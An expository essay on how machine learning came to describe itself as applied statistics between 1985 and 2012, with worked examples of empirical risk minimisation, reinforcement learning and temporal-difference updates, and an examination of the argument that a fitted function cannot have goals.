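# Machine learning as applied statistics, and why it made goals and agency in machines hard to see

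## Models fitted to data and systems that act

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which people build programs by adjusting them to data instead of writing every rule by hand. It has produced spam filters, speech recognisers, game-playing programs and chatbots. In the 2000s many of its researchers described their work as a kind of applied statistics. They saw a model as a function fitted to data, much as an economist fits a line to a scatter of points, and it sounds like a mistake to say that such a function has a goal. But researchers also use machine learning to build systems that make one decision after another, and they routinely call these systems agents. The two descriptions grew up around two kinds of training. Whether describing models as fitted functions made it hard to take the talk of agents seriously depends partly on the history and partly on what a model is.

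### Supervised learning

Supervised learning means fitting a function to example pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the correct output. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, a 2004 book chapter by Barto and Dietterich, x lists a credit card applicant's age, income and credit history, and y is the profit or loss to expect from giving that person a card.

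In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, written at AT&T Bell Laboratories in the early 1990s, Vapnik described the general learning problem with three components. A source produces inputs, drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. A "supervisor" attaches an output to each input. A "learning machine" can implement any function from a given set, one for each setting of its adjustable numbers. Learning means choosing the function from that set that comes closest to the supervisor's answers.

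"Closest" needs a measure, and the loss function supplies it: a formula that scores how wrong an output is. For yes/no questions the usual choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for quantities it is the square of the error. Ideally one would pick the function with the lowest expected loss over everything the source might produce, a quantity that statisticians call the risk. Nobody can calculate it, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) points out, because nobody knows the distribution. So researchers minimise the average loss on the examples they have, and call the procedure empirical risk minimisation:

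$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f \in F} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

Here F is the set of candidate functions, n is the number of examples, and L is the loss function, which scores each candidate on each example. The formula selects the candidate with the lowest average score.

A simple spam filter can be worked through by hand. Flach's *Machine Learning* opens with SpamAssassin, a widely used filter that runs a list of tests on each email, adds the weights of the tests that succeed, and flags the email if the total is high enough. His toy version has two tests and four emails. Suppose instead that there are five emails, x₁ counts the occurrences of the word "free", x₂ counts the links, and the filter flags an email when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than 5. There are three candidate settings of the weights (w₁, w₂).

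| Email | "free" (x₁) | Links (x₂) | Correct label | Score with (1, 1) | Score with (1, 2) | Score with (2, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 2 | spam | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 3 | spam | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 1 | not spam | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | not spam | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 4 | not spam | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Average loss | | | | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0 |

The weights (1, 1) miss both spam messages. The weights (1, 2) catch them but also flag email E, a newsletter full of links. The weights (2, 1) classify all five emails correctly, so empirical risk minimisation selects them. A real program searches over every pair of weights, and here several other pairs, such as (3, 1), would do as well. The finished filter flags an email if 2x₁ + x₂ > 5. It is a fitted function, a rule from inputs to outputs whose adjustable numbers were chosen to match example data.

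A rule with a low average loss on the examples can still fail on new emails. The rule "flag an email only if its counts are exactly (3, 2) or (2, 3)" also has an average loss of 0, but it lets through an email with four "free"s and three links. Researchers call this overfitting, and Flach compares it to a student who memorises the model answers to past exam papers and then meets new questions.

Vapnik's theory says how far the average can mislead. For yes/no problems, with probability at least 1 − η, every function in the set has a true error rate below its error rate on the examples plus a margin of

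$$\sqrt{\frac{h\,(\ln(2n/h) + 1) - \ln \eta}{n}}$$

where h, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of points that functions in the set can label in every possible way. For rules that compare a weighted sum of two features with an adjustable threshold, h is 3. At 95% confidence, five emails then give a margin of about 1.4, which is worthless, since no error rate exceeds 1. Ten thousand emails give about 0.06. If the set also includes every rule that memorises a list of emails, h has no upper limit and the guarantee disappears.

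The guarantee holds for any distribution, but it requires the examples and future cases to be drawn independently from the same one. This is the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption. It implies that what the spam filter does with Monday's email doesn't affect what arrives on Tuesday, which is a tolerable approximation at least until spammers start to reword their messages. The assumption is false for a program that steers a robot, because each turn changes what the robot encounters next.

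The same is true of complicated functions such as neural networks. A neural network is a function built in layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and usually passes them through a simple non-linear step. The weights are its adjustable numbers, and there may be a great many of them. *Philosophy of Science* (2022), a set of graduate course notes, compares fitting a network with ordinary regression, the statistician's method for drawing a curve through data. The two procedures are nearly the same. Each has a function with free parameters, a data set, and a search for the parameters that make the squared differences between the function's outputs and the data small. Vapnik had treated networks the same way. His test case was a five-layer network that read handwritten digits from the US mail, fitted to 9,709 examples and checked on 2,007 others. Plain empirical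 risk minimisation gave 5.1% errors, against roughly 2.5% for people, and methods that also controlled the margin reduced this to 3.3%.

The set-up has hardly changed since. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) still begins with an i.i.d. sample, and the review *Machine Learning* (2025) compares the search for the best function to parameter estimation.

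### Reinforcement learning

Nobody can write down the right move for every chess position or the right setting for every switch in a national power grid, but it is fairly easy to tell a good result from a bad one. Reinforcement learning is used for tasks like these. A system learns which actions to take from rewards, which may arrive long after the actions.

Barto and Dietterich illustrate reinforcement learning with a person trying to get a mobile phone signal in a place with poor coverage. She walks around watching the strength indicator. Each reading measures the signal only where she is standing, so she can't tell from it where to go or even which way to step next. She has to try different places, including bad ones, because she can identify the best only by comparing them. Once she finds a good spot, she remembers it and goes straight there next time.

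The field has its own terms for the parts of this example. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, here the walker. The environment is everything the actions affect and the agent observes, here the building, the phone and the masts. An action is a step in some direction, and the reward is a number that grades the result, here the signal strength. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation, and it can be as simple as "in the cellar, go upstairs; in the kitchen, go to the window". In this usage, any component that chooses the actions is called an agent, however simple it is. Stricter definitions disagree on whether such a component is an agent in any richer sense.

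Barto and Dietterich name two differences from supervised learning. First, the learner picks the inputs, so they do not come from a fixed distribution. Second, the aim is to find the input with the highest reward, which does not require predicting the output well everywhere. A rough map of signal strength is good enough if its peak is in the right place. Sequences of actions add a further difficulty, because a move may bring a reward only much later and may change which moves are available in between. The mathematics of sequential decision-making deals with this difficulty.

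One can turn any supervised learning task into a reinforcement learning task by giving a reward for a small loss, though this makes the task harder. Barto and Dietterich say that in general there is no way to convert a reinforcement learning task into a supervised one.

### One network in both roles

In practice, supervised learning and reinforcement learning often produce the same sort of object.

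Digit reading shows this in its mildest form. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a collection of small test problems from DeepMind, includes the MNIST images of handwritten digits, recast as a problem with rewards. The program sees an image, names a digit as its action, and receives a reward of +1 or −1. Osband (2026), in *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, uses a similar arrangement and calls it "the simplest neural-network RL problem". His network has two hidden layers of 100 units and about 90,000 adjustable numbers. Pixels go in and ten numbers come out, one per digit, as in an ordinary classifier. During training, however, a classifier that answers 7 to a picture of a 1 is given the correct label, while Osband's network receives only a poor reward. It still reaches an error rate of about 0.5%. One could call the result a policy with ten actions or a digit reader, and the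 choice matters little because the answer to one image has no effect on which image comes next.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a convolutional network to play seven Atari games from the screen image and the score. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the design to work of the 1990s and notes its wide use in classifying images; the zip-code reader in Vapnik's paper was an early network of a similar kind. The Atari network had one output for each action the game allowed, between 4 and 18 of them, where the zip-code reader had one for each digit. Each output estimated the future score after that action, and the program took the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random moves to explore. Strictly,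 the policy was the network plus the instruction to pick the largest number. The system beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

Mnih and colleagues wrote that most deep learning methods assume independent samples and a fixed distribution. Game data breaks both assumptions, because successive frames closely resemble one another and the frames the program sees depend on how it is currently playing. They therefore stored past experience and trained on random samples of it, which made the data more like that of supervised learning.

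The board game Go provides an even closer case, because the weights themselves did not change. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) used supervised learning to fit a 12-layer network to a database of games by human professionals, with the position as x and the expert's move as y. The network predicted the expert's move in 55% of positions. The researchers then had it play its predicted moves, without searching through possible continuations, and it beat GnuGo, a conventional Go program, in 97% of games. Nobody had rewarded the network for winning during the fitting. Its skill came from people who were trying to win, so a sceptic can fairly say that any goal in the play was theirs. But the example shows that we can't separate models from agents just by inspecting the network, since the same weights served first as a classifier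 and then as a policy, depending on how the outputs were used.

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) took this further with Gato, a single network that uses the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. The context determines whether it outputs a word, a button press or a joint torque.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

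People who say that statistics kept machine learning researchers from seeing agency in machines are usually making several claims at once, and each claim needs its own evidence.

The descriptive claim is that machine learning researchers in the 2000s saw their field as applied statistics. Books and papers from the period can roughly settle whether they did. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, traces both new tools in statistics and new areas such as machine learning to the challenge of understanding vast amounts of data, and says that many of the tools share foundations but go by different names. Barto and Dietterich call supervised learning the more commonly studied kind of problem. But they also describe machine learning as an active branch of artificial intelligence, so even researchers who knew the statistics well did not all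 describe the field the same way.

The statistical picture is the view that a machine learning model is a fitted function and nothing more. The conceptual claim is about what follows from this view, regardless of who held it. On this picture, talk of a model's goals looks confused. The filter above is the inequality 2x₁ + x₂ > 5, and it seems absurd to say that an inequality wants to keep the inbox clean. Whoever chose the loss function wants that. But the picture may be incomplete. The objection to goals depends mostly on the words "nothing more", and the Go network gives some reason to doubt them, since a full list of its weights would leave out the fact that somebody had connected it to a board.

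The third claim is that the statistical picture delayed the recognition of agency in systems that make sequences of decisions. This claim is causal and depends on much more than the other two. There must have been agency to recognise at the time, researchers must have been slow to recognise it, and the statistical picture must have been the reason, rather than, say, the weakness of the systems then available. Reinforcement learning is an obvious difficulty for this claim, because its researchers already used the vocabulary of agency. Barto and Dietterich, for example, wrote in 2004 of an agent that has to balance conflicting objectives. If there was a delay, either researchers outside reinforcement learning were slow to recognise agency, or researchers in general were slow to take the word "agent" literally.

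## How machine learning came to describe itself as statistics, 1985 to 2012

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested that "applied statistics" would have been a better name than "artificial intelligence". The historian Thomas Haigh objects in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the name would have been wrong for most of the field's history. The dominant approaches to artificial intelligence (AI) from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability. Researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and those who studied learning mostly wanted programs to acquire such rules from experience. By the 2000s, the typical machine learning problem was regression or classification (sorting cases into categories such as spam and not spam).

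Shalizi (2023), in *The Formation of the Statistical Learning Paradigm*, dates the change to roughly 1985 to 2000. Efforts to build learning machines go back to the 1950s, but he thinks researchers today would find many of them hard to recognise. Sebag (2014) describes a gradual move from logical to statistical induction, and then from induction to optimisation. In *Machine Learning*, a 2026 talk on the field's history, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University similarly describes a great variety of approaches in the 1980s, followed by statistics and probability.

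These dates fit the people who studied learning within AI, who took up the statistical approach after 1985. Engineers had already been fitting functions to data for decades under the name of pattern recognition. The Mark I Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s, had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, and training shifted the weights to improve the fit to sample data. Some of these engineers already used the phrase "machine learning". In *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, Mendon-Plasek (2023) criticizes historians for paying little attention to what the engineers meant by it before the 1980s.

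### More methods, simpler tasks

Pat Langley, one of those researchers and an early editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, disliked this direction. In *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems*, an invited talk at the main American AI conference, he reminded his audience that AI had set out to build a "complete intelligent agent", a system that perceives its surroundings, makes plans, carries them out and communicates with other agents (Langley, 1997). Fifteen years earlier, machine learning researchers had done considerable work on language, planning and perception, but he said they now worked mainly on supervised learning for simple classification and reinforcement learning for simple reactions.

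Meanwhile, their methods had become more varied. In 1986, the journal's first year, most people in the field accepted only a few kinds of program as machine learning, mainly those that learned logical rules or decision trees. (A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions that ends in a conclusion.) By 1996 they also accepted neural networks, probabilistic methods, and programs that store old cases and compare new ones with them. Langley approved of this change but complained about the tasks.

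Researchers made the tasks simpler by cutting long processes into single steps. Language researchers, for example, trained programs to choose the sense of a word from the words around it. For the word "bank", x is the rest of the sentence and y is either "river" or "money", so the problem has the same form as the spam filter. Vision researchers who had once treated understanding an image as a process with many stages now often treated it as one classification problem. Even when researchers wanted a robot to learn the effects of its own actions, they often turned the task into a one-step regression problem.

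Langley's counterexamples, such as Zelle and Mooney's CHILL, show what he missed. CHILL learned to work out the grammatical structure of sentences. It built each analysis by choosing one rule at a time to change the analysis so far. The rules it started with let through many ungrammatical sentences. Zelle and Mooney gave it sentences with correct analyses, which it used to label each application of a rule as right or wrong. From these examples it learned when to apply each rule. The learning was therefore supervised, but the finished program used what it had learned to make a sequence of choices, much as the Go network did when researchers connected it to a board.

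Langley was no happier with most reinforcement learning. Its agents mostly moved around small grids, and he saw little evidence that the methods would work in more realistic settings. He also objected that the usual methods estimated the value of each action in each situation and then generalised across situations, which in his view treated every situation as a separate classification problem. He preferred SAMUEL, a system by Grefenstette and colleagues that learned to evade a heat-seeking missile and to steer through a minefield, both in simulation. SAMUEL generated whole strategies, each a set of rules that could interact, and scored each strategy on the overall behaviour it produced.

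This complicates the idea that statistics led the field to neglect agents, since by Langley's standard researchers had lost sight of them in reinforcement learning too. His standard is also demanding, because a system could pursue a goal without being able to hold a conversation.

Langley was a participant in the field with a programme to promote, and his talk gave no counts of papers. He also conceded that total research on learning for language, vision and planning had grown. People who called themselves language or vision researchers were doing this work, so part of the change he described was in who used the label "machine learning". Fourteen years later, the journal published his *The changing science of machine learning* (2011), which was also about the direction of the field.

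### Data sets, customers and an elegant equation

In a footnote, Langley gave three reasons for the change. A repository of data sets at the University of California, Irvine, had made experiments with supervised learning very easy. Companies interested in data mining, the search for useful patterns in large databases, had rewarded work on classification. The mathematical elegance of temporal-difference methods had attracted many people to reinforcement learning.

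A shared data set lets researchers in different places test their methods on the same examples and quickly compare error rates. But the format favours some problems over others. Researchers can check whether a program predicts loan defaults correctly using only a table of past applications, whereas records of a robot's past movements generally can't show what would have happened if it had turned left instead of right. To find that out, a researcher needs the robot or a simulator, and in 1997 these were much harder to share than a file.

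Jones (2018), in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, traces the commercial demand to the airline reservation systems of the 1960s, after which industry collected customer data at an accelerating rate. By the late 1980s the tools for analysing this data seemed inadequate, and in the early 1990s the data mining movement applied methods from pattern recognition, AI and applied statistics to the records. Predicting which customers will leave, for instance, is a classification problem with past customers as the examples.

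The third cause worked in favour of reinforcement learning, though of a simple kind. A temporal-difference method keeps an estimate V(s) of the total future reward to expect from each situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets how heavily later rewards count. Suppose a program estimates a total future reward of 2 from its present square, moves without any reward to a square where its estimate is 6, and uses α = 0.5 and γ = 1. The new estimate for the first square is 2 + 0.5 × (0 + 6 − 2) = 4. The program can learn from the move before the game ends, and repeated updates carry information about a distant reward back one square at a time.

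The essay *Learning and Reasoning* adds another cause, which is how the field judged success. Researchers cared about end-to-end performance, so they preferred to learn policies, which they could test directly. Knowledge in the form of facts is harder to test, because a separate reasoning program has to turn it into answers. The essay says that most machine learning is about learning policies, a striking claim from someone who also describes the field's statistical side. Researchers could evidently use the vocabulary of action even for work that others described as fitting functions.

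Cristianini (2014) used the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's concepts to study the contents of AI's longest-running conference series. In his account, scientists often learn their field's assumptions, including what kinds of question and answer are appropriate, from its success stories. Digit reading seems to be one such story. By 1996 the work on ZIP codes at Bell Labs had led to commercial machines that read cheques. A newcomer who learned the field from this example would learn to ask for labelled images and a low error rate.

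All these causes are practical. In Langley's account, nobody gave up on agents because of an argument that a fitted function cannot have goals. A researcher could work on classification for twenty years because the data were free and the results publishable, without having an opinion on whether such a function can have goals.

### The AI winter and the change of name

Researchers also had reasons to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". In the 1980s companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by human specialists. Sales then slumped and funding dried up in what people in the field call the AI winter. According to Haigh, combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its peak in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. Some companies kept building such systems but called them "business logic".

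Haigh writes that, until recently, promoters of neural networks were more likely to speak of machine learning, deep learning or big data than of AI. The AI winter had left a stigma on that term. Researchers committed to symbols and rules also dominated organisations such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and neural network specialists felt more comfortable elsewhere. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few accepted.

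IBM's speech recognition group had kept its distance from AI much earlier. It did not think of its work as AI, although the American defence research agency ARPA had classed its own speech programme that way. In the 1970s the group's director, Fred Jelinek, gave up on programming the rules of English. His group instead estimated from a large body of text how likely each word was to follow another, and used these probabilities to guess what a speaker had said. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust actions. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process each sentence.

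The change of name is therefore poor evidence of what researchers believed about their models. Someone who wrote "machine learning" on a grant application in 1995 may have thought that talk of intelligence was confused, or may only have chosen the term to help win the grant. Haigh regards "AI" as a fuzzy marketing term, so the older label isn't good evidence of belief either.

### Prediction without a theory of nature

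Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, thought that machine learning researchers and statisticians had very different outlooks, although the phrase "applied statistics" suggests that the researchers adopted the statisticians' outlook. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he pictured nature as a box that takes in x and puts out y, and distinguished two cultures by how they treat the box.

People in the data modelling culture assume a formula for its contents. A common one is

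$$y = b_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{M} b_m x_m + \varepsilon$$

where ε is random noise. They estimate the coefficients b from data and then read conclusions about nature off them. Breiman's example is a study of whether a university paid women less than men. The statistician recorded each teacher's salary, gender and 25 measures of academic performance, fitted the formula, and found that the coefficient for gender was statistically significant. People accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman's objection was that such a conclusion is about the mechanism in the model, and it is only as good as the match between the model and the world. Standard checks offer little protection. When he simulated data in seven dimensions with a controlled amount of curvature, the usual tests did not reject a straight-line formula until the curvature was extreme.

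People in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the process that produces y from x as unknown. They look for any function that predicts y from x and judge it by its accuracy on data they did not use to fit it. Breiman estimated, without a survey, that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture and 2% to the algorithmic modelling culture.

Breiman had joined the second culture as a consultant. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which chemical compounds contained chlorine without paying a trained chemist to examine each one. Breiman had 30,000 compounds with known structures and their mass spectra, which record the weights of the fragments that a compound breaks into. He set aside 5,000 for testing. His team wrote 1,500 yes/no questions that applied to any spectrum, and fitted a decision tree to the other 25,000 compounds. The tree was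 right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the man first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

Breiman wrote in 2001 that algorithmic modelling had grown rapidly over the previous fifteen years, largely outside statistics. The new community developing it, often called machine learning, was "mostly young computer scientists". Jones agrees that these researchers broke with the values, training and publishing habits of academic statisticians, though they used a great deal of mathematical statistics. If machine learning was applied statistics, most statisticians of the time did not practise that kind.

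The gap narrowed later. *A Brief History of Statistical Learning* (James and colleagues, 2013) describes statistical learning as a new subfield of statistics, inspired partly by machine learning and devoted to supervised modelling and unsupervised modelling, which looks for patterns in data that come without correct outputs. Shalizi's notebook *Machine Learning, Statistical Inference and Induction*, begun in 1999, treats "machine learning" as the AI label for questions very similar to those statisticians ask about fitting models. By December 2008, students at Stanford were comparing Andrew Ng's machine learning course in the computer science department with the statistics department's course in statistical learning. The blog post *statistics vs machine learning fight* (2008) calls the contents of the two courses "extremely similar" and the most interesting differences between the fields institutional.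 The courses also differed in content in a way that matters here, because Ng's lecture notes end with reinforcement learning.

Vapnik called the algorithmic attitude instrumentalism. Jones reports that he wrote in 2006 that mid-century statisticians had been realists, who wanted to understand how nature generates the data. He and his colleagues in the Soviet Union were instrumentalists, who treated a model as a tool for prediction and looked only for the function that explained the data best. The realist approach failed on data with very many variables, and Vapnik credited much of the success of pattern recognition to the instrumentalist one. American engineers had developed a similar attitude. By the late 1960s, Jones writes, most cared little whether a neural network worked like a brain, as long as it classified correctly.

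Instrumentalism is a view about how a model relates to nature, so it doesn't settle whether a machine can have goals. It may even support the view that machines can, because a consistent instrumentalist should accept talk of a machine's goals wherever such talk is useful for predicting what the machine will do. But instrumentalism made some questions seem unnecessary, because researchers who judge a function only by its accuracy on held-out data have no professional reason to ask what goes on inside it or what people will do with its output.

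Another of Breiman's projects illustrates the second omission. In the mid-1970s the Environmental Protection Agency funded an attempt to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. Breiman and his colleagues had more than 450 weather variables for every day of a seven-year period. They fitted regressions to the first five years and tested them on the last two, but the project failed because the formula gave too many false alarms. Traffic hardly varied from one weekday to the next, so they treated exhaust emissions as constant and assumed that the weather determined the ozone level. But the forecasts were meant to allow earlier warnings, and at the highest alert level the authorities told all government workers not to drive to work. Accurate forecasts could therefore have reduced emissions. Breiman defined x as the weather and y as the next day's ozone, and left the warning out of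 his statement of the problem.

### A rival description built on agents

While machine learning researchers concentrated on prediction, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made intelligent agents the "unifying theme" of their 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Haigh calls this a departure from the orthodoxy of the 1980s. Universities around the world soon adopted the book for undergraduates, and it became the standard AI textbook.

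Russell and Norvig used the word "agent" so broadly that it covered even a thermostat switch, though stricter tests might exclude it. They arranged agents in four classes. Reflex agents, the lowest class, respond directly to what they sense. Goal-based agents, higher up, choose actions because the actions lead to a goal. Utility-based agents, at the top, weigh possible outcomes by how good and how probable they are. Students who used this book learned to speak of a machine's goals as a routine part of design.

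The same book gave special attention to probability. It drew on Judea Pearl's work from the 1980s on Bayesian networks, diagrams that connect beliefs to observations and are used to update beliefs as new data arrive. Russell later recalled that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps adopted a probabilistic approach within a few years. AI thus took its own turn towards probability, with the agent at the centre. A rational agent needs probabilities because it has to choose before it knows what will happen.

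The neglect of agents is hard to blame on statistics as such, because probability theory suited work on agents and work on prediction equally well. Russell and Norvig asked what a system should do, while most machine learning researchers asked how to predict the value of a variable. Even Pearl, a founder of probabilistic AI, came to find prediction too narrow a task, complaining that current methods were "just fitting a curve to data".

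The language of agents was also common outside the lecture hall. In the 1990s people expected software agents to roam computer networks looking for information and bargains. Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, argued that robots should become intelligent by interacting with their surroundings. By the early 2000s the company he had founded with his students had put millions of robotic vacuum cleaners into homes.

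### Reinforcement learning in the textbooks

The main machine learning textbooks of the period differ in how much room they give to reinforcement learning. Tom Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997) devotes the last of its thirteen chapters to it. Mitchell also introduces machine learning with a program that learns to play checkers, so readers learn about a system that makes sequences of moves before most of the classification methods.

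*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, has no chapter on reinforcement learning in either edition. The first edition (2001) has fourteen chapters, nearly all on supervised learning, and the second (2009) has eighteen. In *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006), Christopher Bishop briefly describes reinforcement learning in the introduction, with a backgammon program as an example, but says it is beyond the scope of the book. In *Machine Learning: A Probabilistic Perspective* (2012), Kevin Murphy calls it a third type of machine learning, less commonly used than the supervised and unsupervised types, and does not cover it in the book's 28 chapters.

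A student could master several hundred pages of Bishop or Murphy without studying any system that makes sequences of decisions. This is good evidence of what textbook writers considered central to the field, but weaker evidence of what they thought a model was. Hastie and his co-authors were statisticians writing about statistical learning, so readers would not expect them to include a chapter on robots. Bishop and Murphy could refer readers to the reinforcement learning textbook that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published in 1998, so leaving the topic out did not mean they thought it lay outside the field.

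### A creature with a goal

Some lecturers taught both descriptions in one course. In March 2010, the Cambridge engineering course "Machine Learning" included three lectures on reinforcement learning. Ghahramani and Rasmussen (2010), in *Lecture 14, 15, 16*, began by asking students to imagine a creature or agent, which could be a human, an animal or a machine. "The goal of the creature is to maximise the rewards it receives", they wrote, or equivalently to minimise its losses.

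They then derived the creature's behaviour from statistics. Their starting point was Bayesian decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action with the lowest expected loss, given its beliefs about the world. They illustrated it with a lottery. A player has one chance in a million of winning 100,000 and otherwise loses 0.9. The expected loss from playing is

$$0.000001 \times (-100{,}000) + 0.999999 \times 0.9 \approx 0.80$$

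and the expected loss from not playing is 0, so the best action is not to play. The calculation resembles the one behind the spam filter, where the aim was also a low average loss. Here, however, the loss depends on what the player does, and the output of the calculation is an action.

Ghahramani and Rasmussen went beyond single decisions and asked how to make a sequence of decisions that achieves long-term goals. They listed three names for the theory that answers this question. Engineers call it optimal control, computer scientists and psychologists call it reinforcement learning, and statisticians call it Bayesian sequential decision theory. Statistics therefore already had a theory of how to act over time, which researchers left out when they equated statistics with curve-fitting.

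The Cambridge course shows that lecturers with a statistical approach could speak openly of a machine's goal in 2010, though Cambridge may have been unusual and one course cannot show what most students learned. The lecturers also used fitted functions to describe how a machine pursues its goal. Later in the same lectures, they considered problems with too many situations to list, such as backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ positions. No program can store a separate estimate of future reward for each position, so they recommended computing the estimate with a function V(s) = f_θ(s), whose adjustable numbers θ the program fits to its experience.

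## The argument that a fitted function cannot have goals

The formula that Ghahramani and Rasmussen recommended for backgammon has adjustable numbers that a program fits to data, and so does a spam filter. People who see all of machine learning this way can give a short argument against talk of a machine's goals:

1. A trained model is a function from inputs to outputs.
2. A function doesn't want anything.
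3. The only objective present is the loss function, and it belongs to the people who chose it.

Therefore, talk of the machine's goals is confused.

The argument rests mainly on the first two premises. The third is a reply to the obvious objection that training seems to have an aim, since it makes the loss as small as possible. According to premise 3, that aim is the engineer's, just as the aim of drawing a good line through a scatter of points is the economist's.

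The word "want" can make the argument look stronger than it is. If wanting requires feelings, premise 2 is very plausible, but then the argument only shows that the machine has no felt desires. A program without feelings could still be goal-directed, meaning the best way to predict its behaviour is by the outcome it brings about. To rule this out, premise 2 would have to make the much bolder claim that a computer running a function never behaves in a goal-directed way.

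### Who held it

Writers who came close to this argument usually relied on only part of it. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher at the University of Washington, wrote in *The Master Algorithm*, his popular 2015 introduction to the field, that "the computer is your tool, not your adversary". In a passage quoted on Goodreads, he tells people to control intelligent machines by setting the goals and checking that the results are what they asked for.

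He gave a fuller version in September 2018, in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*. He argued that machines are unlikely to enslave or exterminate us because "they have no will of their own". Nearly all AI algorithms, he wrote, pursue goals that people program, such as finding the shortest route from a hotel to the airport. The algorithms have a lot of freedom in how they reach a goal, but the goal stays the same as they improve. They automatically discard solutions that make no progress towards it, and people check the results.

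Domingos therefore accepts something like premise 3 but not premise 2. He describes algorithms as driven by goals and denies only that the goals are their own. In the same article, he warns that AIs can take instructions too literally, so it would be unwise to tell a self-driving car to reach the airport on time at all costs. A car that obeyed would be pursuing a goal its passenger chose, but could still do things the passenger would hate.

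Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the book for SIAM News in *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (2015). He liked the chapters on methods but called the book overwrought and sometimes seriously misleading. Domingos had conjectured that a single algorithm could derive all knowledge from data, and Davis found the arguments for this incoherent because they used the key terms in different senses. But he agreed with Domingos that there was no danger of computers developing their own goals and turning on people. He gave no reason, so he probably expected his readers, many of them applied mathematicians, to find the point uncontroversial.

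Other writers emphasised different premises. Collins (2017), in *Pedro Domingos's The Master Algorithm*, described machine learning as a higher level of programming, in which people supply the data and the objective and the computer develops the solution. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the machine learning researcher Yann LeCun argued that intelligence provides the means to reach a goal but not the goal itself. Animals have a survival instinct because they evolved by natural selection, they argued, and AI systems did not. This argument concerns which goals machines are likely to have, and does not rule out their having some. TNW (2019), a technology news site, put it more bluntly: "Computers don't have goals, ideals, and purposes to keep them going."

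These texts all date from 2015 to 2019, so they are good evidence that prominent researchers and commentators found the idea natural then, but weak evidence of what most researchers thought in the 2000s.

### McDermott's warning about names

The argument also draws on an older suspicion of impressive names. Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised his own field for giving parts of programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics". Such a name, according to a summary in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, describes what the programmer would like the code to do instead of what it does. Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his remedy, which is for a researcher who has called a program's main loop UNDERSTAND to rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still believes that it carries out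 some part of understanding.

McDermott criticized a kind of diagram in which a link labelled IS-A connects HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. If we rename STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the program contains only the information that happiness is a G1073. Eliezer Yudkowsky retells the example in *Truly Part of You* and adds that the HAPPINESS node never contained anything but its English name.

The same renaming can be applied to reinforcement learning. In the temporal-difference rule, we can rename the reward r as G0035 and the estimate V as G0036. The rule then tells the computer to adjust one number using another. Anyone who believed that the program had a goal because its author had typed the word "reward" should now have doubts. But the renamed program makes exactly the same moves as before, so a good backgammon program still wins, whereas the happiness diagram explains nothing without its names.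 McDermott's test therefore removes the evidence that comes from names but leaves the evidence that comes from behaviour. He wanted researchers to earn the right to use a word like GOAL, which leaves open that some of them could.

Mitchell applies the warning to AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had said that AlphaGo's goal was to beat the best human players, not just imitate them. Mitchell allows that such talk may be shorthand, and that DeepMind's scientists know that AlphaGo has no goals "in the way humans do". She worries that the shorthand misleads the public and may unconsciously affect how experts think. The phrase "in the way humans do" is important because a system could be goal-directed without having goals as humans have them.

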